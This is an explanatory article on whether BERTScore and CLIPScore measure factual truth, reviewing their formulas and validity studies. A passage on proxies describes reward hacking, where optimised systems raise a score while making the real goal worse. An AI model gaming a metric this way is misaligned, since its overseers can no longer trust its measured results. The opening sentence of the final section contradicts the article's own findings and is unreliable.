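# Do Embedding-Similarity Scores Such as BERTScore and CLIPScore Measure Truth?

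## What do BERTScore and CLIPScore compute, and what would make them measures of truth?

Embedding-similarity scores are automatic grades for machine-written text. A neural network turns the text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does the same with something to compare it with, such as a human-written summary or a photograph. A formula then calculates how close the vectors are. The best known of these scores are BERTScore, which compares two texts, and CLIPScore, which compares a caption with an image. They cost little to run and need no human grader. Researchers use them on summaries, translations, captions and answers to questions.

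People often read a high score as a sign that the text is accurate, and some research relies on the same assumption. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, list studies that use similarity thresholds to decide which answers count as hallucinations, meaning answers with content that neither the source nor the facts support. Duan and colleagues (2024), under one of their rules, counted an answer as correct if its sentence embedding had a similarity above 0.5 to that of the reference answer. Chen and colleagues (2024) used a cutoff of 0.9. Neither cutoff is defined in terms of truth. The scores might still track truth, but finding out requires knowing what they compute and defining "accurate" fairly strictly.

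### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector by which a neural network represents a word, a text or an image. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the geometry. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the top is 0, so the similarity is 0, because the vectors are at right angles. Doubling a to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity in either case, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

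What closeness between vectors means depends on how the model was trained. BERT is a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, blanked out most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text or came from elsewhere in the collection.

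Training on the blank-filling task favors vectors that capture which words fit which surroundings. "Bank" therefore gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and a different one in a sentence about loans, which is why researchers call these embeddings contextual. For the same reason, words that can fill the same blank tend to get nearby vectors. "Upheld" and "lifted," for example, fit about equally well in "The court ___ the ban." The rest of the passage often shows which word belongs, so training creates some pressure to keep their vectors apart, but no particular pressure to put them far apart.

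OpenAI's CLIP places images and texts in one shared space. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in the batch. Training raises the cosines of the N real pairs and lowers those of the N² − N mismatched pairs. With N = 32,768, each batch has more than a billion mismatched pairs.

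Radford and colleagues first tried training the network to predict the words of each caption. That was slow, so they switched to the easier task of picking which whole text goes with which image. This task probably requires less detail. Most wrong captions in a random batch describe something else entirely, so the network can usually match a photo of a dog on a sofa by detecting a dog and a sofa. It rarely has to reject a caption that puts the sofa on top of the dog. The caption treated as correct is whatever text appeared next to the image on the web, whether or not it was accurate.

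### BERTScore

Older metrics count shared words. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a candidate text shares with a reference, a text that people have written or approved as a correct output. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning. BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarities between embeddings.

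The network reads the reference, with tokens x₁ to xₘ, and the candidate, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, and produces one contextual vector per token. (For English, Zhang and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT.) The metric then computes the cosine of every reference token with every candidate token, and each token keeps only its best match in the other text:

Recall: R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

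Precision: P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall is high when everything in the reference has a counterpart in the candidate, precision is high when everything in the candidate has a counterpart in the reference, and F1 combines the two.

Suppose the reference is "court upheld ban" and the candidate is "ban lifted today", with these invented cosines:

| | ban | lifted | today |
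|---|---|---|---|
| **court** | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| **upheld** | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| **ban** | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Recall is the average of the largest number in each row, (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.80. Precision is the average of the largest number in each column, (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.73. F1 is 0.77. Both "court" and "ban" in the reference match the candidate's single "ban", which the method allows.

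These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about BERT, but they illustrate how a contradiction affects the score. The contradicting word contributes one term to an average that also includes harmless differences of wording. In the precision sum, "lifted" falls 0.15 short of a perfect match and "today" falls 0.60 short, so the word that reverses the meaning lowers the score a quarter as much as a word that may be true.

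Zhang and colleagues include an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. The weight of a word is its inverse document frequency, idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w). With natural logarithms, a word found in 900 of 1,000 references gets a weight of 0.11, and a word found in 10 of them gets 4.6. Weighted recall multiplies each row's maximum by the weight of its token and divides the total by the sum of the weights. If "court", "upheld" and "ban" had weights 1, 3 and 2, recall in the example would rise from 0.80 to 0.84, although the candidate is still false. Rarity is a poor guide to which word decides whether a sentence is true, because a word as common as "not" can decide it and yet gets a low weight.

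Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow band, which makes them hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues offer an optional rescaling. They paired a million sentences with other sentences at random and used the average score, b, as a baseline. The rescaled recall is (R − b) / (1 − b), and precision and F1 are rescaled the same way. If b were 0.60, the example's F1 of 0.77 would become about 0.41. Rescaling doesn't change how texts rank, but it makes zero the average score for two unrelated sentences. No point on the scale means "false", and a false sentence on the right topic has much more in common with the reference than a random sentence does.

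### CLIPScore

CLIPScore needs no reference. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, run the image and the caption through CLIP, which gives a single vector for each, v for the image and c for the caption. (They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of every caption, because this slightly improved agreement with human ratings.) The score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

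A cosine can run from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues saw no negative values, and most of the cosines they saw fell between about 0 and about 0.4. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, which stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75, and a cosine of 0.42 would become 1.05, so the score can exceed 1. A score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the caption is right. The multiplication cannot change which of two captions scores higher. The factor of 2.5 suits only one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and other versions may spread their cosines differently.

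When reference captions exist, RefCLIPScore can use them too. It is the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine with any reference caption (or 0, if that cosine is negative). With a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a best reference cosine of 0.85, the result is 2 × 0.75 × 0.85 / 1.60 = 0.80. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so if the CLIPScore were only 0.30, the result would drop to 0.44. In RefCLIPScore, the factor of 2.5 does affect rankings, because it brings the image cosines into about the same range as the text cosines, so the two count roughly equally.

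Both metrics were designed to agree with human ratings of quality, and they did so better than most of the older metrics they were compared with. But a quality rating reflects fluency, coverage and relevance as well as accuracy.

### References, sources and the world

These scores can compare an output with a reference or with its source, meaning the document or image that the output should describe or rely on. CLIPScore compares a caption with its source, the image. Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to compare outputs with references, but it can also be used with sources. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) compares each summary with the article it came from, and *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) also uses the source text in place of the reference. Precision suits this use better than recall, because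 a good summary leaves out most of the article, which lowers recall.

A reference or source can be wrong or incomplete, so agreeing with it is not the same as being true. Suppose a newspaper misprints the height of Mount Everest as 8,489 metres. A summary that repeats the figure agrees with its source but is false. If the summary adds that the mountain stands on the border of Nepal and China, which the article never mentions, that claim is true but has no support in the source.

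Factual consistency and truthfulness are different standards. An output is factually consistent if everything it says agrees with its source, whether or not the source is right. It is truthful, in the sense used here, if it agrees with the facts of the world, regardless of any intent to deceive. Honovich and colleagues chose consistency because, they argue, judgments about the real world depend on what the judge knows and believes. Pagnoni and colleagues say that in summarization the article takes the place of the world.

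A summary can be true even when its source document doesn't support it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one of the machine summaries both correctly say 2016. By a strict standard of consistency, that addition is a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they are true, though they note that the field has no consensus on this. They also found that more than 90% of the outside material in the summaries they studied was wrong, so for the systems of 2020 the strict standard would seldom have rejected a true statement. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) proposes finer labels, under which a sentence counts as fabricated only if the document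 neither supports nor contradicts it and outside knowledge does not support it.

For question answering, Valjakka and colleagues define the two standards in terms of the claims in a model's answer. Under faithfulness, the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answers do not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if it contains a claim that the reference answers contradict, or a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. A bare correct answer passes both standards, while a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail attached, fails both. The standards differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. If the reference is "1969" and the model answers "in July 1969, during the Apollo 11 mission", the answer is true but fails the faithfulness standard. It can also get a low similarity score, because the short reference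 contains nothing to match the extra words.

A high score can indicate a true output only if closeness to the reference or source implies agreement with it, and the reference or source is right. A better metric can help only with the first condition, because even a perfect detector of disagreement would not catch the Everest misprint.

### What validity requires

Psychologists have long used tests to study things they cannot measure directly, such as personality, and they ask whether such a test has construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it targets. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. They recommend measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon".

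A measure of truth should correlate with other measures of truth (convergent validity) and less well with measures of other things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the second requirement with mathematics benchmarks. If one mathematics benchmark tracks another no better than it tracks a geography quiz, there is little reason to say that either measures mathematical ability. The most obvious way for a similarity score to fail this requirement is by tracking topic instead of truth. Off-topic outputs are usually also wrong, so a score that measured only topic would still correlate with accuracy in any collection that contained enough of them.

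A measure of truth should rank a true output above a false one about the same source, image or question, and do so far more often than the 50% that guessing would give. The strictest version of this test uses minimal pairs, two texts that differ in one small respect that makes one true and the other false.

The ranking must also hold when people optimize for the score, whether by generating ten captions and keeping the one that scores highest or by training a model to raise the score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows why a score that works beforehand may stop working then. The paper defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the real goal on the behaviour of some ordinary "base" system. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the real goal worse off than the base system did. In a traffic simulator where a few automated cars influence the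 flow of human drivers, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the automated cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base system.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes one way this can happen. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run long, selecting for length can yield longer answers that are no more informative. The same could hold for similarity. A competent summarizer probably stays close to its source and gets the facts right, so closeness and accuracy go together in its output, but selecting for closeness may not make summaries more accurate.

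How much of this a user needs depends on how they use the score. If they are grading a fixed set of outputs that nobody tuned to the score, it only needs to rank true statements above false ones on the same topic. If they use the score to select outputs or train the model, that ranking must also hold among the outputs that the selection or training produces.

### Yardsticks for testing a metric

In meta-evaluation, researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgments. The result depends heavily on whether they compare system averages or individual texts. Suppose N systems have each translated or summarized the same M documents. In a system-level test, researchers average each system's M metric scores, do the same with its human ratings, and correlate the N pairs of averages. In a segment-level test, they compare the scores and ratings of individual texts.

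A metric can do very well on averages and poorly on single texts, because averaging cancels out errors. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives the example of BLEU, whose scores for translation into English correlated above 0.9 with human ratings for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments. A system-level figure can help someone choose between two translation systems, but it gives almost no information about whether a particular summary is correct.

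System-level correlations also rest on few data points. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between BERTScore F1 and human ratings for 16 systems that translate German into English. For five systems that translate Turkish into English, the correlation is 0.499, and it rises to 0.826 when rarer words are given more weight. Hessel and colleagues describe a hypothetical metric that assigns random scores to the 12 systems in a captioning contest, and they estimate that the best of ten runs would reach a correlation of 0.91. That looks too high, because a random correlation over 12 points has a standard deviation of about 0.3. The best of ten should average a little under 0.5, which would still be high enough to mislead.

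For single texts, the correlation depends on how the scores are grouped. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes three options. Researchers can pool all N × M scores into one correlation, average the correlations computed within each system, or average those computed within each source document. The last option compares the outputs that different systems produced for the same document, so it comes closest to the requirement above that the outputs be about the same thing.

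Researchers can also choose which correlation statistic to use. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores, and a single extreme point can inflate it. Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks. Kendall's compares pairs of texts. In its simplest form, it takes the number of pairs that the metric and the human raters order the same way, subtracts the number they order in opposite ways, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. All three run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.

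Pooled correlations have a trap in them, which partial correlation is meant to remove. Pagnoni and colleagues had people check summaries from two news collections. In one, 92% of the machine summaries contained a factual error, and in the other 43% did. A metric that could tell the two collections apart and nothing more would correlate with factual accuracy in the pooled data. Their remedy is to predict each metric score M from the collection and system that the summary came from, predict each human judgment H in the same way, and correlate what remains:

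partial correlation = ρ(M − M̂, H − Ĥ)

where M̂ and Ĥ are the predictions. With groups like these, that comes down to subtracting the group's average from each score. One metric in their study showed a clear upward slope across the pooled data and almost flat lines within each group. Partial correlation still compares summaries of different articles with one another, so it does not hold the topic fixed.

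Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric puts in the right order, is easier to interpret. On minimal pairs, where one text is true and the other false, guessing gives 50%. Human raters often find two texts equally good, so the measure also has to account for ties. In one of the translation datasets that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53% of the pairs had tied human scores. They give an example with six texts and human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six wrong, because it gives different scores to the four texts that the raters scored equally. A standard version of Kendall's correlation is almost the same for both metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77. Pairwise accuracy with credit for correct ties is 93% for the first and 60% for the second.

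Machine-translation researchers keep revising these statistics. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a variant called soft pairwise accuracy was an official system-level measure at the yearly metrics competition in 2024 and 2025. For single texts, DiIanni and Deutsch propose correlating the differences between pairs of scores instead of the scores themselves (*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, 2025).

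When the human judgment is yes or no, as it often is for factual consistency, metrics are usually evaluated by ROC AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Honovich and colleagues use it because correlations across systems reveal little about how well a metric sorts individual texts. The curve plots the share of inconsistent texts the metric catches against the share of consistent texts it wrongly flags at every possible cutoff, so nobody has to choose a cutoff in advance. The area under the curve equals the chance that the metric ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect metric gives 100%.

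ROC AUC is only as informative as the mix of texts used to compute it. In a set of 50 true and 50 false summaries, for example, all the true ones and 10 of the false ones might be on topic, while the other 40 false ones are off topic. A metric that detects topic perfectly and is otherwise random will score a true summary above an off-topic false one every time, and above an on-topic false one half the time. Its ROC AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% on the full set, but only 50% on the on-topic summaries.

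## Do text-similarity scores agree with human judgments of factual accuracy?

Text-similarity scores agree only weakly with human judgments of factual accuracy. When people check machine-written summaries for errors, the correlation between their verdicts and BERTScore is mostly between 0.1 and 0.35, and models trained to detect unsupported statements usually do better. The large studies date from 2020 to 2022 and evaluated systems that are now obsolete. There is less evidence from recent years, and it does not suggest that similarity scores now measure accuracy any better.

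### Summaries with labelled errors

The most detailed test is FRANK, a benchmark that Pagnoni and colleagues built from 2,250 machine-written summaries of 500 news articles. Half the articles come from CNN and the Daily Mail, where summaries are about three sentences long. The other half come from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Five systems summarized the CNN and Daily Mail articles, and four summarized the BBC articles. Three crowd workers checked each summary sentence against the article, and any who judged it wrong also chose the type of error.

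Pagnoni and colleagues sort the error types into three groups. Semantic frame errors misstate who did what, or when or where. For example, if an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014, a summary might say that the regulator rejected the vaccine, that it approved a COVID-19 vaccine, or that the approval came in 2014. Discourse errors connect statements wrongly, for example by putting human trials before the sequencing of the virus's DNA when the article gives the opposite order. Content verifiability errors are claims that the article doesn't contain and sentences too garbled to check.

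A summary's human score is the average of the verdicts on its sentences. Pagnoni and colleagues correlated these scores with the output of various metrics, using partial correlations to control for system and news collection. These are some of the Pearson correlations:

| Metric | Compares the summary with | All summaries | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | article | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
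| FactCC | article | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | article | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | reference | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS | article | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference. FactCC and DAE are entailment models, which predict whether one text follows from another. FactCC was trained on news text with artificial mistakes, and DAE checks one grammatical relation at a time. QAGS generates questions from the summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the article, and compares the answers.

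BERTScore's correlation of 0.27 is the highest in the "all summaries" column, ahead of checkers designed for the job. This counts in its favor, but less than it seems to. FactCC leads by 0.30 to 0.24 on Spearman's rank correlation, and it also leads within each collection. The comparison with ROUGE-1 is uneven because BERTScore was computed from the article and ROUGE-1 from only a reference. A correlation of 0.27 is also low in absolute terms, since a straight line fitted to the BERTScores would account for about 7% of the variation in the human scores.

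The drop in BERTScore's correlation from 0.35 on CNN/Daily Mail to 0.18 on XSum may partly reflect how few XSum summaries are correct. When nearly all summaries are wrong, accuracy varies little, which lowers the correlation. Suppose that each summary counts simply as right or wrong, and that correct summaries score three quarters of a standard deviation higher than incorrect ones in both collections. The correlation would then be 0.35 if 43% of the summaries are wrong, as on CNN/Daily Mail, and 0.20 if 92% are wrong, as on XSum. But BERTScore's rank correlation falls more steeply, from 0.29 to 0.09, so the metric probably also separates correct from incorrect summaries less well on XSum.

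The same gap in error rates made the uncontrolled correlations look higher. XSum summaries also reword their articles more, so any score that falls as a summary's wording differs more from the article's will separate the two collections.

To see which errors each metric detects, Pagnoni and colleagues recalculated the correlations with one group of errors left out at a time. BERTScore's correlation came mainly from content verifiability errors, in which a summary includes material that isn't in the article. It had little relation to semantic frame errors, in which a summary puts the article's own people and events in the wrong roles.

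A later analysis of the FRANK summaries softens this finding. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) flipped the labels of one error group at a time, separately for each collection. Semantic frame errors contributed to BERTScore's correlation on CNN/Daily Mail, and discourse errors did on XSum. BERTScore therefore detects some mistakes about who did what, but only in one collection, which is still poor coverage for errors of the most basic kind.

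### The advantage of copying

Much of the agreement that does exist may come from copying. A system that lifts whole sentences from an article seldom gets the facts wrong, and its summary also closely matches the article. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors became more frequent as models' sentences shared less wording with the source. FRANK includes results for the pointer-generator network, a type of system that can copy words straight from its input. About 26% of its summaries contained an error on CNN/Daily Mail, where it often copied entire sentences, compared with about 97% on XSum, where copying doesn't produce an acceptable summary.

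*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) allows a direct comparison between BERTScore and a simple measure of copying. Experts rated 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles for consistency with the article. BERTScore F1, calculated against 11 reference summaries per article, had a Pearson correlation of 0.20 with these ratings. The percentage of a summary's words that come from the article, which uses no neural network and ignores meaning, had a correlation of 0.46. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the word count uses the article and BERTScore used the references.

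In the same ratings, BERTScore correlated more strongly with relevance (0.32) and fluency (0.22) than with consistency (0.20), the rating for factual accuracy. As a measure of accuracy, it therefore lacks discriminant validity. When computed against human-written reference summaries, BERTScore looks more like a measure of whether a summary covers the same content as the references.

Similarity to the source article is a useful sign of accuracy only when a system's rewordings tend to be mistakes. The score is weak evidence if the system can paraphrase accurately, which lowers similarity without adding errors, or if it can make mistakes while keeping nearly all the article's words.

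### Supported by the article, or true?

FRANK and SummEval both judge summaries against the source article. Maynez and colleagues also checked whether summaries were true. They took 500 XSum articles, each with the journalist's own summary and summaries from four systems, and had three annotators mark every passage that the article didn't support. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the machine summaries containing such passages were true anyway.

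| Metric | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Entailment model | 0.43 | 0.26 |

(These are Spearman correlations. "Faithfulness" here means that the article supports everything in the summary.)

BERTScore did no better than counting shared words. The entailment model, a version of BERT trained on pairs of sentences, did about twice as well on both faithfulness and truth, even though whole news articles were very different from its training material. Question answering did worst, so designing a method to check facts doesn't guarantee that it is reliable. Every metric correlated less with truth than with faithfulness, as one would expect, because none of them can look up whether an unsupported claim is right.

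BERTScore was also at a disadvantage in this study because it compared each system's summary with the journalist's. The annotators found content that the article didn't support in 77% of the journalists' summaries, though Maynez and colleagues presumed those summaries to be true. A system's summary that resembles the journalist's may therefore resemble the parts that nobody could derive from the article.

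The system with the highest average BERTScore, which started from a pretrained BERT, was also the most faithful. Among the other three, the order by BERTScore (75.7, 75.2 and 74.3) was the reverse of the order by faithfulness (20.7%, 21.5% and 24.7% of summaries without unsupported content), so a researcher who used BERTScore to choose among them would have picked the least faithful. The differences in BERTScore between those three weren't statistically significant, however, so they don't show that a higher score means less accuracy.

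### What happens when someone adds errors on purpose

Natural summaries differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of an error. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, therefore put errors into correct summaries and watched the scores. They proposed five conditions that a measure of factual consistency must meet:

1. Its scores lie between two reference points, the score of an unrelated summary and the score of a correct one.
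2. It falls as the number of errors rises.
3. It does so for different types of error.
4. It meets the other conditions in different fields, such as news and dialogue.
5. It correlates with human judgments of factual consistency.

BERTScore seems to do well on the second condition, but its scores fall only slightly as errors are added. On XSum, the original summaries averaged 83.76. Summaries with one, two and three wrong names or other entities averaged 83.53, 83.36 and 83.21, a correlation of −1.00 with the number of errors. That correlation rests on only three averages, though, and the size of the fall matters more. Three errors in a one-sentence summary lowered the score by 0.55 points, about 15% of the 3.68-point drop from replacing the summary with one for a randomly chosen article.

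The fifth condition was harder to meet. Gabriel and colleagues labelled the errors in machine-written summaries, 250 from XSum and 250 of chat conversations. A good metric's scores should fall as errors increase, so the correlation should be negative. BERTScore's correlation with the level of error was −0.17 on XSum, the strongest of the ten metrics they tested, but 0.03 on the conversations, which is indistinguishable from no relation.

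The two results are consistent. The controlled test compares a summary with a damaged copy of itself, so the topic, the length and nearly all the wording stay the same, and even a tiny effect shows up in the average. Summaries of different articles differ in all these respects, so a fall of 0.2 points per error probably gets lost among score differences unrelated to accuracy. This second comparison is the relevant one for anyone who wants to know whether a particular summary is correct.

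### Eleven datasets and four kinds of text

*TRUE* covers more than news summaries and uses a measure that is easier to interpret in practical terms than a correlation. It converts 11 existing datasets of summaries, dialogue replies, factual claims and paraphrases into one format, with each text labeled consistent or inconsistent with its source, and reports each metric's ROC AUC as a percentage.

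Two of the best methods were entailment models. One, listed in the table below as the entailment model, is a language model with 11 billion parameters that estimates the probability that the text follows from the source. The other, SummaC, compares every sentence of the text with every sentence of the source, keeps the best match for each sentence of the text and averages the results. BERTScore precision works in almost the same way, but it compares tokens instead of sentences and uses cosines instead of entailment probabilities. SummaC averaged 81.4 and BERTScore 71.4, so BERTScore's weakness probably comes from what it calculates for each match rather than from matching and averaging.

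The third strong method, Q², generates questions from the text, answers them from the source and uses an entailment model to compare the two sets of answers. Here are the results for BERTScore, for a simple count of shared words, and for two of the stronger methods:

| Dataset | Type of text | BERTScore precision | Shared words (F1) | Entailment model | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | summaries | 84.3 | 76.1 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
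| SummEval | summaries | 77.2 | 61.4 | 80.5 | 78.8 |
| Maynez and colleagues' data | summaries | 62.8 | 46.2 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| QAGS-CNN/Daily Mail | summaries | 69.1 | 63.8 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| QAGS-XSum | summaries | 49.5 | 51.1 | 83.8 | 70.9 |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 87.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 79.7 |
| Q² dialogue data | dialogue | 70.0 | 65.9 | 72.7 | 80.9 |
| DialFact | dialogue | 64.2 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 86.1 |
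| PAWS | paraphrases | 77.5 | 51.1 | 86.4 | 89.7 |
| FEVER | factual claims | 63.3 | 51.8 | 93.2 | 88.4 |
| VitaminC | factual claims | 62.5 | 61.4 | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| Average without FEVER and VitaminC | | 71.4 | 63.8 | 81.5 | 80.7 |

(The averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC had trained on examples from them.)

BERTScore's average is about ten points below the entailment model's, even though its embeddings came from a network trained on an entailment dataset, which gave it an advantage. With RoBERTa-large, the network that BERTScore's inventors used for English, the average was 70.1.

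BERTScore's results vary widely around this average. On QAGS-XSum, it scored 49.5, no better than chance. That dataset has only 239 summaries, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower, but the entailment model's 83.8 is far outside that margin. A shortage of correct summaries lowers the correlation on FRANK's XSum half, but it can't explain the result here, because 48.5% of the QAGS-XSum summaries are consistent. This dataset suggests that BERTScore does have difficulty with short, heavily reworded summaries.

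On BEGIN, by contrast, BERTScore had the best result of any single method, 87.9. The dataset consists of chatbot replies that should be based on a passage from Wikipedia. Counting shared words worked nearly as well, at 86.4, because the grounded replies share many more words with their passage. Their average word overlap was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for the ungrounded replies. No other dataset in the collection has even half as large a gap, and on QAGS-XSum the two averages are almost identical, at 0.082 and 0.080. Many of BEGIN's ungrounded replies are also obvious failures, including some that are off topic and others so generic that they would fit any conversation, so a method that detects topic well will do well on this dataset.

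BERTScore's result of 84.3 on FRANK probably also overstates how well it detects factual errors. *TRUE* combines the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum summaries into one dataset without controlling for their different error rates, so part of the score may come from telling the two collections apart. On the two QAGS datasets, which keep the collections separate, BERTScore scored 69.1 and 49.5.

The false paraphrases in PAWS contain almost exactly the same words as the originals, often with two names exchanged. BERTScore reached 77.5 on this data, while counting shared words reached 51.1, so contextual embeddings do capture something that a bag of words can't. But ROUGE-L, an old metric based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, reached 82.2, so sensitivity to word order would be enough to explain BERTScore's result.

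The human labels contain mistakes too. When Honovich and colleagues rechecked 100 randomly chosen examples, they found 10 annotation errors. They found 35 among 80 examples that the three best methods all got wrong. Such errors limit how accurate any metric can appear, but they don't explain the gap between BERTScore and the entailment model, because both were tested against the same labels.

### A good ranking can still give bad verdicts

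ROC AUC does not test the choice of a cutoff, which every practical use requires. Someone filtering out inaccurate summaries usually has to choose the cutoff without labelled examples of the exact texts they will filter. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, simulated this with nine of the *TRUE* datasets. For each dataset, Opitz used the other eight to fit a curve that converts a metric's score into a probability that a text is consistent. Texts with a probability above 0.5 counted as consistent.

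| Method | Average ROC AUC | Average accuracy with a borrowed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 71.4 | 58.9% |
| Entailment model | 81.5 | 74.0% |
| SummaC | 81.4 | 73.6% |
| Q² | 80.7 | 75.0% |

All the methods did worse, and BERTScore declined the most of these four. Always giving the more common verdict in each dataset would be right about 65% of the time, based on the proportions in *TRUE*. BERTScore fell short of even this low standard, although nobody would know the more common verdict in advance.

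The worst case was SummEval, where BERTScore had a respectable ROC AUC of 77.2 but an accuracy of 21.3% with the borrowed cutoff. That cutoff rejected nearly all the summaries, although about 82% of them are consistent. Rejecting every summary would have given 18.4% accuracy. When Honovich and colleagues picked a cutoff using SummEval's own labels, accuracy was 73.7%.

The ranking was the same in both cases, and only the cutoff changed. Opitz traces such failures to differences in how scores are spread across metrics and datasets. Here, most of the texts used to set the cutoff were single sentences compared with passages of about 25 words, while SummEval compares summaries of about 60 words with articles of about 360. A BERTScore that is high for one kind of comparison can be low for the other. A cutoff that works on one dataset may therefore be nearly useless on the next, which is a serious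 problem for any study that uses a round number such as 0.5 or 0.9 to separate correct from incorrect texts.

### Agreement depends on the task

Some studies find strong agreement between BERTScore and human ratings. In *BEAMetrics*, Scialom and Hill (2021) collected human ratings of "correctness" from 11 datasets and correlated them with automatic metrics that used human-written references. For BERTScore F1, the Pearson correlation was 0.73 on one set of simplified sentences and 0.62 on descriptions of data tables, but 0.13 on the SummEval summaries and 0.12 on answers to general-knowledge questions.

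Scialom and Hill attribute the pattern to how much freedom a task allows. A given sentence can be simplified correctly in only a limited number of ways, so an output that differs greatly from all the references is probably wrong. A question or an article can have several good responses with different content, and judging them takes knowledge that isn't in the references, so similarity to a reference is a much poorer guide to their quality.

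Even the high correlations have limits. On the table descriptions, BERTScore correlated at 0.62 with correctness and at 0.60 with fluency, so it can hardly have been measuring correctness in particular. Systems that do badly on one quality tend to do badly on others, so a metric that detects one weakness can correlate with ratings of them all. The number of references also matters, since the correlation on simplified sentences fell from 0.73 to 0.61 when BERTScore used one reference per sentence instead of all the available ones.

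In a test of question answering, five systems each answered 1,800 questions, and people marked the answers as correct or incorrect. ROUGE-1, the older metric, had a correlation of 0.36 with these marks, about three times BERTScore's. Many factual answers consist of a name, a date or a place. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so it gives no credit for the wrong name, while BERTScore compares embeddings, which can be similar for two different politicians or cities.

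### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Text-similarity scores probably agree with human judgments of factual accuracy, although few researchers have tested this directly. Scialom and Hill warned in 2021 that it would become harder for metrics to reflect human preferences as systems improved. One reason to expect this is that older systems produced many summaries that were garbled, off topic or full of invented material, which are the failures similarity scores detect best. As these failures become rarer, metrics have to distinguish between fluent, relevant texts that differ in a detail.

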